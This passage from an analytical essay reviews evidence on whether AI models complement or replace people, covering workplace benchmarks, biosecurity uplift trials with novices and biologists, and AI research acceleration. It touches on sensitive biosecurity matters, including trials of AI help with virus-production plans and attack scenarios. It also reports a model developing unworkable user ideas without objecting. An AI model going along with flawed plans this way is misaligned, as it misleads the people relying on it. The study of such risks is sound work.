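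A job also involves more than producing documents. Epoch AI noted that the economic effects of AI remained muted even after models had matched the experts. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported tests of models on work Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, judged by the standards it applies to human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In February, models had failed every task in a smaller attempt to automate one researcher's job. Hong, Burnham and Bye think models do better on conventional benchmarks partly because designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. A score of 65 percent doesn't show how much work remains for people. A research plan that met two thirds of the requirements could take ten minutes to correct, or starting again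 could be quicker.

A low score on the Remote Labor Index is likewise weak evidence that freelancers are safe. An agent that completed 90 percent of every project but never finished one would score zero, yet a freelancer who finished the last tenth of each could then do the work of several. A high score would be stronger evidence of substitution, at least for projects that have a complete brief and need no further contact with the client. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right for any single benchmark, since employers also need to trust a system and reorganise work around it.

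Researchers can use a test of finished work to measure teamwork by letting a person help the AI. When agents failed a job, Upwork, a freelance marketplace, had experts give them feedback and let the agents try again. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, the agents then completed roughly one in five of the failed jobs, and the best agent completed 51 percent overall. But the researchers didn't let agents retry the failed jobs without feedback. If agents would have completed 15 percent of the failed jobs that way, the feedback made the difference in only about one in twenty.

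### Simulated users

*GDPval* drew on hundreds of experts and, by Epoch AI's estimate, probably cost millions of dollars. Repeating it for each new model, with professionals using the model, would cost far more, so developers have good reason to want simulated professionals instead.

The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell a language model to behave like one. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than the real participants and predicted the participants' results poorly. One likely reason is that a model playing a worried patient can still identify which symptoms matter. Kulveit and colleagues expect simulated users to show too little human bias, fatigue, emotion and variety, and would use them only for early screening. Haupt and Brynjolfsson say that researchers do not yet widely trust any simulator.

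Training a language model on records of human behaviour can make it act more like people. *Centaur* (2024) describes a language model, not a human–AI team despite its name, that researchers trained on the choices people made in psychology experiments. On a test built from seven such experiments, it behaved more like people than the original model did on all ten measures. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs doesn't show that the model works as people do. This matters to benchmark designers because they want to know how people will respond to an assistant that doesn't exist yet, and a model that imitates past choices for the wrong reasons could predict those responses badly. Choices in psychology experiments also differ greatly from deciding whether to trust a chatbot's diagnosis.

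Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on their own records of people answering questions with a chatbot. On new questions, this training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by more than 20 points. However, the new questions involved the same chatbots as the training records, so the result didn't test whether the simulator could predict how people would use a better model.

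The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its purpose. Suppose simulated users always score ten points higher than real ones. A developer could still use them to pick the more helpful of two assistants, because the error is the same for both. But if the AI alone scores 60 and real people using it score 55, simulated users would score 65. S would be 1.08 instead of the true 0.92, and the developer would conclude that people improve the AI's results when they actually make them worse.

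## Biology: novices, experts and models working alone

If results from simulated users are off by ten points, a developer could misjudge whether a model lets an untrained person do dangerous biology. Researchers in this field have therefore tested real people, from students with almost no laboratory experience to biologists with doctorates. The participants do harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, some on a computer and others at a laboratory bench.

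In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. That score doesn't measure what someone with no training could do with o3, and two studies published in February 2026 had very different results on that question.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight tests

Zhang's team recruited two sets of novices. The first was ten people, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, who worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having access to language models and having only the internet. The second was 47 people who could program. They typically did one coding task each and stayed in one condition. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI access could consult several models,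 including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Zhang's team describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so U is closer to 3.5. The effect varied a lot between tests.

| Test | Novices with the internet | Novices with models | U |
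|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| A long design task in virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

In the first two tests, people had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely worked.

The long design task is the only one of the eight tests where models didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the task, so the internet group already had most of what a model could have found. Amin and colleagues' model predicts this result. However, only 15 people did the task, so the five-point difference is weak evidence.

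Experts had answered the questions in four of the tests with the internet but no AI, and novices with models outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7 percent to the experts' 22.2 in virology, and 41.3 to 31.0 on human pathogens. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. Time alone doesn't explain the novices' scores, because novices without models also had up to 90 minutes and scored 5.1 percent in virology. Experts with 90 minutes might still have scored above 27.7 percent on that test.

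### Did the novices relay the models' answers?

The loss in use mentioned earlier was large on two of the tests below and absent from the other two.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Working with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% | 1.32 |

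The 41.1 percent is an average over several models, and the 21.1 percent is the score of the best one.

If the novices had relayed the answers of a model that scores 49 percent in molecular biology, they would also have scored about 49 percent. They scored half that, so they must have missed at least 24 of every 49 questions that the model could solve alone. Part of the loss may have come from using weaker models, since the novices could choose among many and sent only a third of their messages to the most popular one. The rest must have come from prompting poorly or rejecting good answers. On a question with several true statements, changing one of them is enough to make a right answer wrong.

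Zhang's team had a language model label the behaviour that novices described in their written comments. About 80 percent of those with models had asked for a direct answer at least once. About 83 percent had checked something a model told them, and half were unsure which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The labels cover only what people chose to write about, so they miss anyone who pasted in a question and didn't mention it. Still, they suggest that people relied heavily on the models and also interfered with the answers.

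The novices were poorly placed to interfere with the models' work. When those with models said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for those without models. One participant noticed that two models gave contradictory answers and did outside research to settle the question. That is sensible, but someone who can't follow the research will often reach the wrong answer.

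There is also evidence that people added something. They submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, and on most tests the scores of those with models kept rising, while the scores of those without hardly changed. An extra hour therefore raised scores more with models than without them, which is the pattern of complementarity in the time test described earlier. But people may have used the hour to ask a second model or to request a long automated research report, which they did in 37.5 percent of tasks, and a gain from either would be elicitation.

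### Unequal conditions

The models working alone answered each written question in a single response, with no worked examples and no follow-up. The novices could exchange several messages with the models and search the web. These conditions favoured the novices, which makes their losses in molecular biology and on LAB-Bench more convincing.

It makes their win on Humanity's Last Exam less convincing, and the sample was also very small. The test had 18 questions, each answered by one person, so their 27.8 percent is five right answers and the best model's 21.1 percent is about four. The study's clearest case of synergy is therefore a difference of about one question. A few participants also found the full questions online, which led the researchers to stop the test early.

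On the long virology task, by contrast, the unequal conditions mostly favored people. People received the source paper and the models did not, although the models reliably found the right literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The researchers had also left a required section out of the instructions for people, so for one part they marked people on seven criteria and the models on ten. These scores can't show whether people improved on the models.

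Counting refusals as failures generally makes the AI-alone score understate what a model can do. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two of the tests Zhang's team used, but did very well on the ones they answered. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model, and nearly 90 percent of the novices with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. If refusals are the only reason the model scores poorly alone, the person working with it is contributing persistence rather than knowledge of biology.

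The study used models from the first half of 2025. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 working alone scored 56 percent on the virology test, twice what the novices scored with the older models. It is unknown whether novices using Mythos 5 would also score twice as high.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The main evidence on physical work is Hong and colleagues' trial, run by the non-profit Active Site. Its 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions or teacher. Very few people in either group completed the core sequence of three tasks.

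Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task. The core tasks are the second, third and fourth.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

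No single difference is statistically significant across all participants. The gain in keeping cells alive becomes significant (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) if we count only people who attended nearly every session. However, dropping participants after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis, which pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85 percent probability that models help at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a threefold one is unlikely.

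People with models also got further. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the internet group. In the cell task, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. This progress is real help, but a nearly finished product earns no credit in these tasks, and the only step where the internet group did better was the last step of joining DNA.

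The novices' own ability mattered in both groups. In the internet group, the same few people tended to succeed at different tasks. About nine people produced the virus, and five of them also joined the DNA correctly, compared with only 18 percent of the whole group. In both groups, people who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to keep their cells alive, and the link was about as strong with models as without (odds ratios of 1.84 and 1.95). If the models had substituted for the novices' own reasoning, the link should have been weaker in the group that used them. The trial was too small to rule out some weakening, but there is no sign here that the models eliminated the differences between more and less able people.

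### Hands were only part of the problem

The results for individual tasks don't fit well with the idea that the novices' lack of manual skill explains the difference between the two studies. Models seem to have helped most with keeping cells alive, which depends on careful handling and on seeing when something looks wrong. They didn't help people finish joining DNA, which depends more on working out sequences and choosing the right materials, things a computer ought to be good at.

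The transcripts show that the mid-2025 models were part of the problem on this task, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but their requests were correct about as often. Newer models may no longer be part of the problem, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments.

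Physical skill was also a limit, but both groups could get help with it from YouTube, which they rated as more useful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what the hands should do. More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected for a skill people usually learn by working beside someone. For manual skills, free videos may already provide much of what a chatbot could add.

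The models also seem to have disappointed people. Between weeks two and eight, people with access to the models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavy users did no better at the cell task than light users. Four in ten users never uploaded a picture, so the models had no images of what those people were looking at.

Pictures don't always solve this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final study used text. Three of five novices with ChatGPT o1 completed the task at the first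 attempt, compared with one of five without it. This is barely evidence of uplift, because the groups were so small and experts helped anyone who got stuck. But the red button error illustrates that novices need some knowledge they can't get from a model that has never used the machine.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

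| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest out, mainly because they thought almost a third of novices could do the work with just the internet. After years of doing such work, they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to help less than the superforecasters did, as their two medians imply a U of 1.3 and the superforecasters' imply a U of 2.

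This matters for any evaluation that relies on expert opinion instead of a control group, because an expert who correctly judges a model's instructions to be clear may still misjudge what a beginner could do with them.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those increases are small given how much models have improved on written tests. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

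### A model with trained hands

The Active Site trial had no AI-alone condition, because a language model can't do bench work. One remedy described earlier is to have trained people carry out the AI's instructions exactly. An experiment by OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio comes close to this.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of copying DNA. The model proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and gave it the results for the next round. They answered its clarifying questions but offered no ideas. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of starting material.

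Here the AI replaced people in deciding what to try. It is hard to say how well it did so compared with human scientists, because none tried to improve the method over the same number of rounds. The figure of 79 compares the improved method with the original, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-5 is ahead of a biologist. The problem also suited a model, because every experiment took a day or two and produced a number to maximise.

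In a further test, a robot carried out one of the improved versions. The improvement over the standard method was nearly as large as when people did the work (2.13-fold compared with 2.39-fold), but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies of cells in total. Its results could show which of two methods was better, even though it was far less successful than a trained person at carrying out either one.

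Models of the same generation helped novices little in the Active Site trial. The tasks were different, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to training, but it suggests that a model's ideas are much more useful to someone who can already carry them out.

### Experts with a model

In an early trial, published in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks involved in planning a biological threat, with and without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old. The trial is still interesting because the experts appeared to gain more, whereas in customer support novices usually do.

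In 2026 Anthropic ran one of the few biology trials with all three conditions and reported it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus. Graders scored the plans on a 96-point scale and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

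The six biologists with only the internet earned 37 percent of the marks on average, and the 12 with Mythos Preview earned 64 percent, so U is 1.7. The biologists with the model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, and the model working alone made an average of 4.0 over five runs.

On average, then, the biologists added nothing to what the model could do alone. This looks like substitution, even though they were trained biologists rather than novices. But five runs are very few, and the model working alone had extra tools that the biologists' version lacked. The averages may also hide contributions by individual biologists. The best of the five runs did better than about 83 percent of the 12 biologists, so roughly two of them beat every run. The best biologist's plan had two critical failures, while every run had at least three. Those two biologists may have had knowledge the model lacked,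 or they may have been lucky, since the best of 12 attempts will usually beat the best of five.

A group of ten biologists using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for a group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at the task. Its group had three days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, and with about ten people in each group, differences of this size can arise by chance. The difference between 4.3 and 4.0 is much smaller.

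### Where expert judgement still counted

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists work with Mythos Preview on attack scenarios. The median specialist said it saved meaningful time but was less useful than consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Most could steer it to a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps. Ten biologists from outside the speciality then tried a similar exercise with the same model, and external graders judged none of their plans to be both substantially improved by the model and likely to work.

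The graders noticed that when a user proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model developed it in detail without objecting. A specialist would drop the idea at once, which is one reason the same model is more useful to specialists. This is complementarity, because the person judges which ideas are worth pursuing and the model adds speed and breadth. The comparison is imperfect, because the specialists rated their own plans and strangers rated the others.

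Several specialists said the model helps users most with subjects they know least about. One cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting its mistakes outside their own field. If so, users' ratings of how much an AI helped them will be highest in the subjects where those ratings are least reliable.

The card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports a contrary result. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world leaders in the field, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three specialist teams on both quality and feasibility.

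Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, that is plausible but far from proven. If all six were equally good, general teams would take the top two places one time in five. The result is consistent with specialist knowledge no longer mattering, but it could also happen occasionally if that knowledge still helped a little. There were also no teams without the model, which we would need to show that it closed the gap. The model did not attempt the task alone, so we don't know whether either kind of biologist was necessary.

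If the result holds up, the model complemented the generalists by substituting for the specialist, much as the customer-support assistant let novices do what experts did. But the generalists also had help from someone skilled in using language models. The novices in Zhang's study had no such help and missed a good part of what the models could do. Skill in elicitation may be replacing subject expertise, at least for now.

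Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Compared with two eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of about 36 times. This figure is a guess, because nobody made the plans without AI, and the virologists' forecasts show that experts can be very wrong in estimates like this.

The same card reports that in chemistry, the model could do more for users with more expertise and prompting skill. This result fits the Mythos Preview exercises better than the crop exercise. The results of those exercises are compatible if specialist knowledge matters little when the answer is in the published literature, but matters more when someone has to notice that a plausible plan will fail.

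### Later models and different mistakes

In August, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it released to the public with added safeguards, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks but still needed human input. SecureBio's own biologists based that judgement on using the model, without a control group, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

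A benchmark in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, gives some idea of how much experts and models could still gain from each other. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview solved 82.6 percent of the problems that at least one member of an expert panel could solve. It also solved about 30 percent, or about seven, of the 23 problems that no one on the panel could solve. Since the model and the panel each solved problems the other missed, together they would do better than either alone if they could always tell whose answer was right.

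It is hard to tell whose answer is right. For the seven problems the panel couldn't solve, an expert would have to accept an answer they couldn't have found and might not be able to check. The novices in Zhang's study had the same difficulty with most questions, and more experts will have it as models improve.

### Knowledge, judgement and manual skill

Models have most clearly replaced human skill in finding and combining published knowledge. English graduates with a model could answer questions that virologists found hard, and the models' advantage disappeared when the researchers supplied the key paper. By 2026 a model could write a long technical plan about as well alone as with a trained biologist. People's own knowledge added little to these results, and novices often made them worse.

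Models have amplified expert judgement, meaning the ability to see that an approach won't work, catch a mistake before it spreads, or choose a simple plan over an elaborate one. Specialists said that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both tended to over-engineer, so someone with good judgement could get more out of them. The conclusion about expert judgement is the least secure of the three, because it rests mostly on specialists' own ratings and on exercises without control groups, and it is also the most likely to change with the next model.

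Models have largely not replaced manual skill. Novices probably got further with a model because its instructions gave them the next step, but they still had to carry it out themselves. The robot shows that machines may eventually take over some of this work, but that would take a different kind of progress from the kind that raises scores on written tests.

This division suggests that people who lack only the specific knowledge have most to gain from a model. Novices lack all three skills, and a model supplies only the knowledge. Specialists already have all three, so a model mainly saves them time. A laboratory technician or a biologist from a neighbouring field has practical skill and some judgement, and a model can provide the specific knowledge they lack. None of these trials measured what such people could make in a laboratory with and without a model.

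## Software and AI research: acceleration and automation

An AI agent can write, run and fix a program by itself, whereas a language model needs a person to carry out physical laboratory work. Developers can therefore hand over their work one task at a time until the AI does all of it. Much of AI research can be handed over in the same way, because it consists of writing code to train or test a model, running it, and using the results to decide what to try next. As developers and researchers hand over more tasks, each person gets more done, which looks like complementarity until the AI can do everything.

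### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours. An AI takes over a share s of the work and finishes it in no time. The researcher still needs 100 × (1 − s) hours, so the project speeds up by a factor of:

1/(1 − s)

This is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If the AI works k times as fast as a person rather than instantly, the factor is 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

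| Share the AI does | Human hours left | Speed-up if the AI is instant | Speed-up if the AI is ten times as fast as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 10 |

Until the last row, the AI makes human work more valuable. When 90 percent of the work is automated, a project that used to take 100 hours of a researcher's time takes ten, so each hour produces ten times as much. Once the AI can also do the last step, an hour of the researcher's time adds nothing. Someone who tracked only output per researcher would see growing gains and no sign that the researcher was about to become replaceable.

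The right-hand column is more realistic for AI research, because experiments take computing time no matter who designs them. In that column, going from 90 to 100 percent automation less than doubles the speed, so most of the acceleration can happen while people are still necessary. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it.

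The formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence, that nobody checks the AI's work and that people don't fill the time they save with new tasks. A researcher may start a second project while the AI works on the first, which raises output per person by more than the speed-up of either project. Checking lowers the speed-up. If an AI instantly does 90 percent of the work in a 100-hour project but the researcher needs ten hours to check it, the project takes 20 hours and the speed-up is five instead of ten. People who use the time they save for tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before will finish many more tasks without producing much more of value.

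We also can't infer s from a speed-up. A project could go twice as fast because the AI did half of the work instantly, in which case people have lost half of their work. It could also go twice as fast because a person and an AI together did every step in half the time, in which case people may have lost none of it.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of AI in programming is now dated because it tested tools from early 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who had an average of five years' experience, according to Fortune. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects, typically an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Since every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

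Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Yet they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, according to a later analysis by METR researcher Kwa (2026).

METR measured developers with and without the AI, but not the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the AI could have finished some of the tasks by itself. If it could, the developers might have saved time by handing those tasks over entirely and doing the rest without AI. The slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is still relevant because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

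### When people won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, it published results covering more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
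| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from taking part.

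A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that AI shortens from ten hours to nine each, and three that it shortens from 20 hours to two each. AI cuts the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent.

The three missing tasks are probably also the ones where the AI does nearly all the work, so a trial without them will underestimate substitution as well as benefit. In the remaining tasks, the AI helps a bit and the developer still does most of the work.

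Timing tasks was also a problem when developers ran several agents at once. They worked on something else while an agent was busy, so some found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade people to give up AI for a while. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, but those tasks would be less like their real work. Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would also prevent this, though METR expects that even more people would then refuse to take part.

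Without a human-alone group, researchers can't calculate uplift, but they can still find out whether people add anything to the AI's performance. If the AI alone does better than people alone, the synergy ratio S compares people using the AI with the AI by itself, and neither condition requires anyone to give up AI. Researchers would still need some human-alone data to confirm that the AI is better and to notice if people's own skills are declining. But AI-alone runs are more useful for detecting substitution than data from developers reluctant to work without AI, and they are much easier to get.

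Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they again rely on beliefs that may be mistaken. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent to a survey thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value, as it would if people used AI for many things that weren't worth doing by hand. Looking back, the respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown, although among different people.

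### What agents finish alone

METR also tests AI agents without people and reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

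Human times serve only as a measure of difficulty here, and an uneven one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some tasks no person succeeded, so the human time is an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so we can be more confident of the trend than of any single horizon.

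An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a developer 27 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that it can replace a developer for that long. If the developer recognises failures instantly and redoes those tasks, the average task takes 13.5 hours of human time, a twofold speed-up. If checking each task takes three hours, the average is 16.5 hours and the speed-up is only about 1.6-fold. Letting the agent try again would help in both cases. This benchmark uses tasks with checkable answers, where failures are easiest to recognise, so it covers the work that is easiest to hand over.

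METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI evaluations the models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but for now people who can tell which questions are worth asking can still contribute.

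### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed unaided 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code that serves models to users.

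The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they do other work as well. Putting it straight into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.85, which would be right only if these tasks were all of their work. If such tasks made up 60 percent of their time, agents would take over 28 percent of the total and the speed-up would be about 1.4, before subtracting any time for checking.

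The difference between 79 and 25 percent also affects how people spend their time. Suppose an engineer splits their time equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code. If agents complete tasks at OpenAI's rates and the engineer does the rest, serving code goes from half of the engineer's work to 78 percent. The engineer's skill at monitoring then becomes less valuable, and their skill at serving code limits how much they get done.

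An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one intervention by a person. A success rate that included those tasks would combine the AI-alone and human-with-AI conditions. Even separate rates wouldn't show how much people contributed, because an intervention could be a crucial correction or a message telling the agent to carry on.

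The same post gives a clear example of AI complementing some people by replacing others. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell as agents got better at this, and one team stopped holding sessions. The researchers got help faster, while the colleagues who used to provide it had less of that work to do.

High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, made up very little of what the agents wrote. This could mean that agents are bad at planning, that researchers don't want to delegate it, or just that a plan is much shorter than a program. A single sentence from a researcher can determine what an agent does for the next two days, so the amount of text or running time is a poor measure of who contributed what.

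### Why did progress speed up at Anthropic?

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

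METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

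To say how much of this was due to AI, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. The human-alone condition would be a second Anthropic that does research without AI, and no such company exists.

METR's public reasoning is mostly by elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR describes the estimate as substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, so outsiders can't check the most important step. Cotra works at METR but had no part in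 the assessment.

Ruling out other causes works only if none has been overlooked. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments that now covers METR's assessment. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic may have got the same boost from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI also found that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a sudden speedup isn't in itself evidence that AI is helping with research.

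A year of scores from one company is too little to distinguish these explanations, but more data should help. A new training method would most likely produce one jump in the rate of progress, which would then stay roughly constant. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising as the agents improve, at least until another bottleneck limits progress.

### Who gets the credit when inputs work together?

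Another objection concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to:

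(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles too. Doubling labour alone would have raised progress by 46 percent, and doubling compute alone by 37 percent. The remaining 17 points require both increases. Someone could correctly credit AI with 46 percent of the gain, which it would have achieved alone, or with 63 percent, which would disappear without it. When inputs complement each other, no single percentage describes how much one of them contributed, so METR's 80 percent depends partly on what METR counts as AI's contribution.

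### Assisted researchers or automated research?

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubled pace wouldn't show whether AI was helping researchers or replacing them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI, and a doubling from either would meet it.

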